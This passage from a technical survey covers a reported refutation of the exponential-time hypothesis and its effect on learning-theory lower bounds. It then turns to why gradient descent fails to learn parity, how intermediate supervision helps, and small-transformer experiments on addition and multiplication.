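The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), however, turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes/no variables to satisfy a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". According to the hypothesis, any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. On October 26, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within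 a day. It presented an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on October 16 without human input, along with a proof in the checker Lean. By late November there was a simpler refutation, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. Take the conditions "x or y" and "y or z", which five of the eight settings satisfy. The conditions share y, so one cannot count solutions for each separately. Replacing y in the second condition with (1 − T)y + Tz turns the count into the straight line 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition mentions only z, so the count is the product of two separate counts, 3 × 1 = 3. This value and the slope there, −2, give the true count of 5 at T = 0. The full algorithm does the same with curves of higher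 degree, reconstructing them from points where a large problem nearly splits into small ones.

Both laboratories' algorithms take 2^(C n log log n / √log n) steps for some constant C. The factor multiplying n in the exponent shrinks very slowly as n grows. By Dias and Lima's calculation, the algorithms would be faster than trying all 2^n settings only beyond about 10^32 variables if C = 2, and only beyond about 10^126 if C = 3. Szeider's threshold for OpenAI's actual algorithm, mentioned earlier, is far higher.

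The refutation of ETH therefore removes the justification for some results in learning theory. In 2022 Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier showed that, if ETH holds, the known exhaustive methods for training a network with one hidden layer on d-dimensional inputs are essentially the best possible. That conclusion now has no support, though the refutation does not provide a faster method. It also refutes SETH, a stronger hypothesis which says that exhaustive search is nearly optimal when conditions may be long. Arturs Backurs, Piotr Indyk and Ludwig Schmidt had used SETH in 2017 to argue that several training problems need close to quadratic time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites these refutations as a reason to look for lower bounds that need no hypothesis.

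Weaker hypotheses can replace much of what was lost. Another hardness result by Froese and colleagues relies on a different conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], which *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) develops as a basis for lower bounds on running times. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis from 1990, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99), or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with it. The paper applies this hypothesis to several problems, including the division into teams with groups of three people. Blum and Rivest's translation needs only one input per person and a few extra, so the bound carries over to their three-unit network. Fitting that network to examples with N inputs would have taken 2^(cN) steps under ETH, and still takes more than 2^(N^0.99)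 under the 1990 hypothesis.

Cryptographic hardness is affected even less, because it usually requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists. The generators in Daniely and Vardi's proof are a partial exception. Each output bit depends on only a few seed bits, so the new algorithms can find an n-bit seed in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c > 0, once n is large enough. That rules out exponential security but not the weaker security their theorem requires. The algorithms don't help against AES. Finding a key from 230 examples becomes a 3-SAT problem with about 7 million variables, one for each gate in each example. Even with C = 1, the guaranteed upper bound would be about 2^4,800,000 steps, while trying every key takes 2^128.

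In 2011 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the 99% versus 51% result to threshold units that also receive products of up to d inputs, but they had to assume the unique games conjecture, a 2002 proposal about how hard approximation is. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's October results, includes a Lean-checked proof of that conjecture by a reduction from 3-SAT, so the 2011 result now requires only the assumption that P ≠ NP.

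The difficulty of exact training also has a new upper bound. Until September, the best general result was that every problem in ∃ℝ can be solved with polynomial memory. Meiburg (2026) then published a proof in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof. The first level of this hierarchy consists of questions such as whether more than half of all n-bit strings pass a given fast test. At each further level, the test may use answers from the level below. Meiburg's proof places ∃ℝ in the fourth level, and a similar proof that OpenAI released in October places it in the twenty-sixth.

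This covers exact training of ReLU networks, since that problem is in ∃ℝ. It does not cover transformers with ordinary attention, because the attention formula contains exponentials. It also does not provide a usable algorithm, because the first level of the counting hierarchy already contains NP.

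## Why does gradient descent miss functions that a network can represent?

Some functions are easy to learn with one algorithm but practically impossible to learn with gradient descent. The standard example is the parity of an unknown subset of bits. A small network can represent it, a few dozen examples determine it, and basic algebra recovers it almost instantly. But a network trained by gradient descent can do no better than chance even after very long training.

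### Learning an unknown parity

Suppose someone secretly picks some of n bit positions. Each example is a random string of n bits, and its label is the parity of the bits in the secret positions. There are 2^n possible sets of secret positions.

Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, finds the secret quickly. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the secret set and 0 if not. Each example then gives an equation s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ = y, in which 1 + 1 counts as 0 because only odd and even matter. Take three bits and the examples 110, 011 and 111, with labels 1, 1 and 0:

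s₁ + s₂ = 1
s₂ + s₃ = 1
s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Together, the first and third equations give s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the secret positions are 1 and 3. For n = 30, forty random examples are enough to determine the secret positions with probability above 99.9%, and solving the equations takes tens of thousands of elementary operations.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, show why the gradient is so much less useful. If we write each bit and label as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one, the parity of a set S is the product of the bits in S, written h_S(x). Two different parities are uncorrelated because their product is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two sets, which is +1 for half of all strings and −1 for the other half.

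For a network with output f(x) and squared loss ½(f(x) − h_S(x))², the gradient for a single weight, averaged over all strings, is

average of f(x)g(x) − average of h_S(x)g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The first average is the same for every secret. Only the second depends on S, and it is the correlation between g and the right parity. Since the 2^n parities are uncorrelated, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g², just as the squared coordinates of an arrow add up to its squared length. Averaged over the possible secrets, the squared second term is therefore at most the average of g² divided by 2^n. Adding up all the weights gives

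variance of the gradient across secrets ≤ G²/2^n

where G² is the average squared length of the output's gradient. For n = 30, the informative part of the gradient is typically no more than 1/√(2^30), or about 3 × 10^−5, of the scale G.

The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, so a deeper or wider network does not help unless it makes G extremely large. Training follows almost the same path whatever the secret is. At n = 50 the ratio is 3 × 10^−8, below the rounding error of a 32-bit number. Real training also estimates the average from a batch of b examples, which adds a sampling error of around G/√b. Pushing that error below the signal takes about 2^n examples, which is the number of possible strings.

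Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to represent any of these parities. Accuracy fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

The bound averages over secret subsets, so it does not apply to a parity that the designer knows in advance. But random starting weights favor no input position, so a typical subset of a given size is as hard to learn as a random one. This argument does not show that the parity of all n bits is hard, because only one subset has size n. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* covers that case for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and slightly noisy gradient descent.

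Gaussian elimination can find an unknown parity from clean labels, so gradient descent's failure to learn it is a limit of the optimiser. Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because each wrong label gives a false equation. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that theorists believe every algorithm needs about n^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to find the k relevant positions from even slightly noisy labels. If the theorists are right, the failure on noisy labels is a computational limit.

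### Statistical queries

The same argument applies to many methods other than gradient descent. Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries in the 1990s to study learners that tolerate wrong labels. A statistical query learner chooses a function of the input and label with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data source, accurate to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. For instance, it could query how often the third bit and the label are both 1.

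Gradient descent on large batches is a form of statistical query learning, because each component of the gradient is an average over examples, and sampling and rounding make that average approximate. If no efficient statistical query learner can solve a problem, this kind of training cannot solve it efficiently either.

For an unknown parity, the true answer to a query again consists of a part that is the same for every secret and a correlation with the right parity. At most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with any given query. For all the others, an answer that omits the correlation is within the tolerance, so one query can rule out at most 1/τ² secrets, or a million for τ = 0.001. With 100 bits there are about 10^30 secrets, so ruling out most of them takes about 10^24 queries. Gaussian elimination is not subject to this limit because it uses the exact bits of individual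 examples.

### A network built to learn anything learnable

A theorem in Abbe and Sandon's *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) seems to contradict all this. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can learn that class almost as accurately on a suitable network of polynomial size. The starting weights depend on the algorithm but not on the function being learned. For unknown parities, the accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

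Some of the network's weights serve as memory, and gradient steps write each new example into them. The rest of the network runs the chosen algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. This works because a gradient from a single example retains the details of that example, whereas an average over many examples blurs them. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with such a network, but their theorem means that any proof that gradient descent fails must restrict the batch size, the precision or the starting weights.

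Their own negative theorem restricts the first two. It covers full-batch training with fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, Gaussian noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10) in each step, and loose limits on the learning rate and the gradients. For large enough n, no polynomial-size network trained this way learns an unknown parity with accuracy above ½ + 2^(−n/10), whatever its starting weights. Noise this small would hardly affect Gaussian elimination if it were added to the labels.

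*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how the power of gradient descent depends on batch size and gradient precision. Suppose the computer rounds each component of the gradient, a number between −1 and 1, to a multiple of ρ. One example can change the average over a batch of b examples by about 1/b. If bρ is below 1/8, the rounded gradient still reveals exactly how many examples in the batch have a given property. A specially built network can use such counts to narrow a batch down, bit by bit, to one example and recover it in full. It can collect as many examples as it needs this way and run any learning algorithm on them. If b is much larger than (log n)/ρ², the network can do no more than a statistical query learner.

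| Result | Starting weights | Examples per step | Noise or rounding | Unknown parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and Sandon, emulation | Built to run a learner | 1 | A little noise allowed | Learned |
| Abbe and Sandon, large batches | Any | All, or very many | At least a tiny amount of noise | Not learned |
| Abbe and Sandon, noisy start | Any, plus random noise | 1 | More noise, small steps | Not learned |
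| Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, fine rounding | Built to run a learner | Fewer than 1/(8ρ) | Multiples of ρ | Learned |
| Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, coarse rounding | Any | Far more than (log n)/ρ² | Multiples of ρ | Not learned |

With ρ = 1/256, emulation works for batches of fewer than 32 examples. With ρ around 10^−7, roughly the precision of 32-bit numbers, it works for batches of up to about a million. Ordinary training often falls within these limits, so batch size and precision alone do not explain why it fails on parity. The more likely reason is that training starts from random weights, which contain no circuit for Gaussian elimination. Theorems about random starts are less complete. The result in the third row of the table requires extra noise in every step and a bound on the derivatives of the loss. Abbe and Sandon only conjecture that training without added noise also fails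 when a function has a negligible correlation with randomly initialised networks.

### What makes a function easy for gradient descent

If only k of the n bits matter, there are far fewer possible secrets. For k = 3 and n = 30 there are 4,060, so the informative part of the gradient can be as large as 1.6% of the total scale, about 500 times the maximum for an arbitrary subset.

Barak and colleagues tested such sparse parities on n bits, of which k mattered, with n up to 30 and k from two to four. They tried 15 configurations of simple networks, including ordinary relu networks of various widths, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one learning rate gave perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. A simplified transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a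 multiple of k, which is close to the best that any statistical query learner can do. That is still many steps compared with the amount of data required, since about 20 examples are enough to identify three positions out of 30.

In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Training was not just a random search for weights that worked, since none of a million runs finished unusually early, and the time to success depended much more on the starting weights than on the random draw of examples.

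The gradient for a hidden unit explains the slow progress. For the weight on bit i, the gradient depends on a correlation involving the parity multiplied by bit i. If bit i is in the secret set, multiplying removes it from the parity and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the product has k + 1 bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, put the correlations at a random start at about n^(−(k−1)/2) for bits in the set and n^(−(k+1)/2) for the others. With n = 100 and k = 4, these are 0.001 and 0.00001. The weights on the right bits therefore grow a little faster, long before the output improves.

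Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz mainly study functions that training can learn in stages. A function of n bits, each ±1, can be written as a sum of products of those bits. The function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds to the ones before it, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The researchers conjecture that training on fresh examples takes about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n steps if the leap is 1.

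| Function | Leap | Steps for n = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The first function contains the third as its last term, but is much easier to learn. Once training has found x₁, the product x₁x₂ contains only one unknown bit, and each later product likewise adds only one. In one experiment the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 of 100 bits. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before each new product. The largest leap is 5 new bits, which corresponds to about 10^8 training steps, while the product of 14 bits alone would need about 10^26.

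The proof covers a narrower case than the conjecture. It applies to certain functions of normally distributed inputs and to networks with one hidden layer, trained one layer at a time with modified gradient steps. The conjecture assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows, and it excludes some exceptional functions and specially built networks like those of Abbe and Sandon.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent from an ordinary random start cannot train a deep network to learn a function unless a three-layer network can approximate that function at least slightly better than a trivial predictor. At such a start, each component of the gradient varies smoothly with the input, so a wide enough three-layer network can approximate it. If no such network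 correlates with the target function, the gradient hardly does either, and the weights barely move.

A deep network can represent a sawtooth curve exactly, but gradient descent does not learn it. The network produces the curve by repeatedly folding the interval from 0 to 1 in half. Twenty folds give about half a million teeth, which a shallower network of reasonable size cannot approximate even roughly. The width that the theorem allows the three-layer network grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With hundreds of inputs, such a network can approximate so many functions that the theorem excludes very little.

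Malach and colleagues prove that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn a class of functions if and only if some kernel method, which adjusts only the weights on fixed features, can weakly approximate the class. No kernel method can do this for parities, so no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn them.

### Sensitive functions and transformers

Transformers have a further difficulty with parity because of its high sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, and for parity that is every bit of every input.

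Attention takes averages, so flipping one of N input bits tends to change the result by only about 1/N. Later parts of the network must magnify this small difference to change the answer. Layer normalisation can do so because it divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation, which may be close to zero. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of long inputs, small random changes to its weights usually destroy this magnification. The weights that compute such a function therefore sit at isolated points, where the loss rises steeply on all sides.

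Kövér and colleagues instead count the inputs that are completely insensitive, meaning that no single flip changes the answer. They study a transformer with L layers, a list of D numbers at each position, and randomly drawn weights. They prove that, with probability 1, it has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) insensitive inputs of length N once N is large enough. For D = 65 and L = 2, that is N^11. The weights that compute a function with fewer insensitive inputs at all lengths have zero volume in weight space, so random starting weights almost surely miss them.

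| Function | Insensitive inputs | Average sensitivity | Volume in weight space | Training at moderate lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | None | N | Zero | Fails |
| First bit | None | 1 | Zero | Succeeds |
| Majority | Nearly all | About √N | Above zero (conjectured) | Succeeds |

### From "missed at the start" to "unlearnable"

Kövér and colleagues call functions such as parity provably unlearnable, but their proof is about random weights and involves no training. A region of weight space with zero volume can still be easy for training to reach. For example, if the data follow y = 2x and the model is y = ax, a randomly chosen a has zero probability of being exactly 2, but gradient descent moves a directly toward 2.

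They give two reasons for thinking that the bias survives training. First, Bayesian inference reweights random networks by how well they fit the data, so a region that starts with zero probability stays at zero. They acknowledge that gradient descent is not exactly Bayesian inference, though other work finds a link between how well randomly drawn networks generalise and the volume of good solutions. Second, they trained transformers on several functions and found that the preference for low sensitivity persisted.

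The function that returns the first input bit is the best counterexample. It has zero volume for the same reason as parity, but their own transformers learned it reliably. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent succeeds on a closely related task, computing a linear function of the numbers at one fixed position. The proof assumes a fixed input length, normally distributed inputs and a simplified one-layer transformer.

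These results are compatible because the zero-volume theorem concerns arbitrarily long inputs. Almost every choice of weights fails beyond some length, but that length depends on the weights and may be far longer than any input in use. In practice, layer normalisation adds a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with this constant cannot compute any function with a fixed margin at all lengths, unless the answer eventually stops depending on the input. That excludes even majority, which transformers learn well. But with a common value of 10^−5, each layer can magnify differences by a factor of about 300, so the theorem has little bearing on inputs of a few hundred bits. At such lengths, the parity gradient bound and the steep loss around sensitive solutions explain the failure better than zero volume does.

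A larger volume does reduce the number of examples that a learner needs, at least for one idealised method. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, analyse a learner that draws random weights until they fit every training example. If random weights compute the right function with probability p, then

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They use this to bound the data a transformer needs for tasks such as recognising balanced brackets. But the search can take about 1/p guesses. With p = 2^(−1000) and both ε and δ at 0.01, about 71,000 examples suffice, but the learner may need 2^1000 guesses. Gradient descent can be much faster than this, so the volume of good solutions does not determine how long it takes.

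### Intermediate steps as a training aid

The most effective way to teach a network parity is to train it on intermediate results. The parity of a long string is hard to learn all at once, but each step of a running count involves only two bits, the parity so far and the next bit. The gradient for such a step correlates strongly with the right answer.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of sloping lines. The network saw k pictures and had to output whether the number of lines that sloped one way was odd or even. Training on the final answer alone became much slower as k grew, until there was no visible progress. With an added loss for the slope of each line, the network learned more in 2,500 steps than it did in 20,000 steps without it.

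In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies and colleagues (2022) proved that labels for intermediate results help a simple sequence model learn the parity of half of the n input bits. The model can reach any desired accuracy in a number of updates polynomial in n if it has these labels, but otherwise stays close to chance unless the number of updates is exponential. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that combines the secret bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. If training supplies the correct earlier steps, the transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient update.

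A model can sometimes reuse a step that it learned for another purpose. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) starts with a transformer trained to detect whether the first and last symbols of a string match. That transformer can compute parity without further training if it is applied repeatedly to its own outputs.

Intermediate steps could help by allowing more computation, as chain of thought does, or by making good weights easier to find. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) separates these two effects in small four-layer transformers. Models that wrote out a chain reached perfect accuracy on parity at every length from 8 to 256 bits, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained only on the final answer, with no chain, reached 66% at 8 bits and 50% at greater lengths. A third group also had no chain to read back but received running targets during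 training, and it solved parity in 15 of 18 runs. Weights that solve parity in a single pass therefore exist, and the running targets enabled training to find them.

Such labels are often unavailable. Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, propose a curriculum that doesn't need them. In stage k, only the first k bits vary and the rest are fixed at +1. After each stage, the model's final list of numbers becomes an extra input for the next stage. If that list encodes the parity of the first k bits, the model only has to combine that parity with one new bit in the next stage.

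They tested this on the parity of ten secret positions among 20 bits, using a one-layer transformer and 20 random starts. With both the curriculum and the extra inputs, accuracy stayed nearly perfect through all 20 stages. With the curriculum alone, accuracy declined steadily as more bits were involved, and with neither it stayed at 50%. Some of the difference may reflect a representation limit, since one-layer transformers cannot compute parity at every length.

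The theorem covers a single step of this process. It assumes that the latest thought already encodes the previous parity perfectly, and it updates only the part of the attention layer that determines how much attention each position receives. With probability at least 1/4, one large gradient step then puts at least 99% of the attention on the latest thought. In practice, training on later stages can reduce accuracy on earlier ones, so on harder tasks the training procedure returns to the earlier stages when this happens.

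The curriculum removes the need to label intermediate steps, but someone must still choose inputs whose later bits are all +1 and obtain their answers. The answer for such an input is the parity of its first k bits, which is the label that an intermediate step would have had. A learner that receives only random strings cannot choose its inputs. Anyone who can choose them can find the secret set without training, from the labels of the strings with a single 1, as in the earlier four-bit example.

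## When training fails at a task, is the architecture or the training at fault?

Theory explains why gradient descent fails to find weights that compute parity, even though such weights exist. Most tasks have no such theory, so when a network fails to learn one, people have to identify the cause by experiment. A single set of weights that works proves that the architecture can do the task, but even a thousand failed training runs don't prove that it can't.

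### Four tests

| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights by hand | They do the task | The architecture can represent the function, at least for the inputs covered |
| Measure accuracy on the training data | It stays low | A shortage of examples is not the problem: good weights do not exist, or training missed them |
| Measure accuracy on the training data | It is high, but new inputs go wrong | Several solutions fit the data, and training found one that does not generalise |
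| Start training from a known solution | Its loss is lower than random starts ever reach | The optimiser misses a better solution |
| Change the data format or the supervision and keep the architecture | Training now succeeds | The architecture was not the obstacle |

None of these results establishes a representation limit, because that takes a mathematical proof, like the one for parity and one-layer transformers. Low accuracy on the training data after a short run is also weak evidence of a limit, since the networks in the memorisation experiments needed hundreds of passes over the facts to memorise them.

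Setting weights by hand is laborious, so researchers have written compilers that do it. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for short programs and a compiler that turns each program into transformer weights. In its program for parity, each position starts with its own bit as its parity and a "done" flag that is on only at the first position. In each layer, an attention head copies the parity and flag from the position to the left. If the left flag is on and the position's own flag is off, the position combines the two parities and turns its flag on. For the string 101, the parities are 1, 0, 1 at the start, 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The last value, 0, is the parity of the whole string.

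The compiler breaks the program's logic into rules such as "if the left flag is on, the own flag is off, the left parity is 1 and the own parity is 0, set the parity to 1". For each rule, it creates a hidden unit that switches on only when all the rule's conditions hold, and the unit's output weights write the new value.

A string of N bits takes N − 1 layers, which all share one set of weights, so longer strings need more layers but no new weights. Because the depth grows with the string, the circuit bounds on fixed-depth transformers do not apply to this design, and results about it do not carry over to those transformers. The design also leaves out layer normalisation, which most real transformers have.

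A compiled program allows a finer test of training. *ALTA* describes running the program on every training input, recording all the variables before and after each sub-layer, and training the small network of ordinary units on those pairs while the compiled weights handle the rest. If this works where training on final answers failed, the final answers gave too weak a signal. Shaw and colleagues found that this training was enough in some cases but still failed in others, for instance because of how the model encoded positions.

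The same tool can show when the training data is insufficient. If deleting part of a program changes no answer on the training set, some of the compiled weights can change freely without affecting those answers. For example, if no training string contained more than a single 1, the rule that combines two odd parities into an even one would never apply, and the data would not determine its weights.

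In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) started training from compiled parity weights. They compared the ordinary loss with one that counts the bits needed to describe the weights plus the bits needed to correct the model's errors. The second loss should favour short, general rules.

| Starting weights | Loss | Bits for the weights | Bits for the errors | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
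|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not counted | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Under the ordinary loss, training from a random start came within 25 bits of a perfect score on the training data, so the optimiser almost fully minimised the loss. Itiss the general rule because short strings do not single that rule out. Under the description-length loss, the compiled solution scores about three thousand times better than anything training found from a random start, so there the optimiser clearly failed. Changing the loss replaced the problem of choosing among solutions with the problem of finding the best one, which training also failed to solve.

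### Ten-digit addition

The clearest public comparison of hand-coded and trained weights is AdderBoard, a leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. In early 2026, the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train such a transformer. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 weights and OpenAI's Codex one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the leaderboard to the public. An entry must write each answer one digit at a time and get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The code around the model may contain nothing specific to addition.

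AdderBoard ranks hand-coded and trained models separately. In its April 2026 listing, the smallest hand-coded model had 10 weights and the smallest trained model had 62, both with perfect scores. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already reported a trained model with 57 weights in March, which also got every test sum right.

Papailiopoulos's notes on the contest mention a "parameter cliff" at about 800 weights, a sharp drop in accuracy that several researchers had observed. Contestants later built accurate networks with less than a tenth as many weights, using more compact designs and better training. The cliff was therefore not a limit on what such small networks can represent, though it could easily have been mistaken for one.

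Addition needs few weights because each digit of the answer depends on little more than its own column and a carry. In February 2026 Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, worked out a construction with about ten. It adds the two digits in each column, then combines three neighbouring columns with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. For 358 + 467 the column sums are 7, 11 and 15, so the hundreds column gives

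7 + 0.1 × 11 + 0.01 × 15 = 8.25

and the whole part, 8, is the right digit. The method fails when a carry comes from further away. For 1,995 + 5 the thousands column gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 1.99, and the whole part is 1 instead of 2. Liu puts the accuracy at 99.5%. That is right for single digits, but nearly 4% of whole ten-digit sums would contain an error, so the shortcut would miss AdderBoard's threshold.

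Liu's trained network needed 181 weights. It is not a true transformer, because it uses a fixed window of neighbouring digits instead of attention. Liu attributes the difference to two obstacles in training. Weights that differ by factors of ten are hard to learn, and ReLU units can get stuck at zero. Extra units give training more chances to avoid both problems.

The tiny parameter totals on AdderBoard depend on what counts as a weight. Under its rules, a number used in several places counts once, and fixed position encodings don't count. Zarechnev's model uses three numbers to place all ten digits on an arc of a circle, where an ordinary table would have twenty numbers. It uses one block of ten weights for three different purposes. Another ten constants, which stay fixed during training, don't count. A rival contest does count frozen numbers, according to *About the Addition Competition*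 by the investment firm Paradigm. Under that rule, the model would have up to 67 parameters.

Neither contest's total includes what the designer builds into the formula, such as arranging the digits in a circle or writing numbers backwards so that carries move in the order the digits are read. Some hand-coded entries also rely on 64-bit numbers. The totals therefore measure how much the weights must still supply after a person or an agent has built in a good deal of knowledge about addition.

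Zarechnev calls the difference between hand-coded and trained models a discoverability gap and puts it at a factor of 1.43, using a hand-coded model with 40 weights. Against the ten-weight model, the factor is nearly six. In both comparisons, the hand-coded and trained models have different architectures. To attribute the whole gap to training, one would have to show that the ten-weight design itself fails when trained from many random starts.

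*MicroAdder* contains a better-controlled experiment. Long carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are the hardest cases and the rarest. A carry from the last column travels through all nine others in about one of every two billion random sums. Zarechnev first made such sums 30% of the training examples and removed them whenever accuracy on single digits passed 90%. Accuracy then dropped, the examples returned, and the cycle repeated. With 75 weights, about one run in ten succeeded. A new curriculum raised the share to 80% and phased the long carries out on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. All three runs with this curriculum succeeded, using 74 weights.

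The architecture had hardly changed, so most of the earlier failures came from the training. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate of 100%, because a recipe that worked 60% of the time would succeed in all three about one time in five. But if the rate had still been 10%, the chance of three successes would have been one in a thousand.

Failed runs are also easy to overinterpret in this setting. Zarechnev found that giving all the normalisation steps the same weights ruined a model with 170 weights but worked in much smaller models. With a single hidden unit in the layer that detects carries, the model got only 60% of the digits right. This result shows only that training failed with one unit, though Zarechnev may be right to conclude that addition requires two.

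### Multiplication

In 2023 several groups reported that language models could not reliably multiply numbers with several digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) recall that when a model with two billion weights was fine-tuned on the task, its accuracy plateaued at 95%. Some newer commercial models multiply correctly, though they may be using tools. Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest case in which ordinary training fails and another method succeeds. They found it in a two-layer transformer multiplying two four-digit numbers.

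To see what makes the task hard, write the digits of the two numbers from the right as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. Column k of the answer collects every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before. For 12 × 34 the column totals are

- 2 × 4 = 8, which gives the digit 8,
- 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1,
- 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives the digit 4,

so the answer is 408. In a product of four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten different products.

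The researchers trained the models on 80,800 examples in four ways.

| Layers | Training | Whole products right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Answers only | About 1% |
| 12 | Answers only | About 1% |
| 2 | Written working, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 | Answers, plus a target for each column total | 99% |

The training examples in the third row at first contained all the intermediate steps. After every pass over the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The finished model therefore had the same input and architecture as the first row's model. A two-layer transformer can evidently represent four-digit multiplication, so the failures in the first two rows were failures of training.

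Trained on answers alone, the two-layer model got about 81% of individual digits right, but about 1% of whole products, even on its training data. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two, then the third from the right, but it never learned the middle four, even after sixty passes through the data. In the successful model, the first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collected the ones needed for each column. The model trained on answers alone had not developed these connections.

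Bai and colleagues based the fourth method on this diagnosis. They attached a simple linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and added its error in predicting each column total to the training loss. The model never wrote out its working. As they acknowledge, this remedy is specific to multiplication, because someone has to know in advance which intermediate quantity matters.

Wei (2026) replies in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication only looks hard because people write the numbers in a line. Wei lays out the products of their binary digits on a two-dimensional grid, where the cell in row i and column j contains aᵢbⱼ. Every step then involves only neighbouring cells. Values move diagonally towards the first column, where each cell keeps a 0 or 1 and passes half of what is left down as a carry. For 5 ×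 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the totals in the first column are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1. Resolving the carries gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, which is 35 with the smallest bit first.

A network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits, then got every tested product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Five other designs, including transformers with over 6,000 weights, learned single steps perfectly on the same grid but failed when Wei applied them repeatedly to larger grids.

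The result shows that the rule is simple and that training can find it. It doesn't isolate the effect of the layout, because Wei changed several things at once. The new network looks only at a small neighbourhood and runs about n + 2 times for n-bit numbers. It rounds its output to whole numbers after every step, which stops small errors from building up. The training data supply the correct next step, so the network doesn't have to learn from final answers. The grid also contains all the products of single bits already, so the network only has to add and carry. The transformers' failure on the same grid also suggests that the layout wasn't the only problem. Bai and colleagues give better evidence about why transformers fail, because they kept both the layout and the architecture fixed.

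### How well do theories predict what transformers learn?

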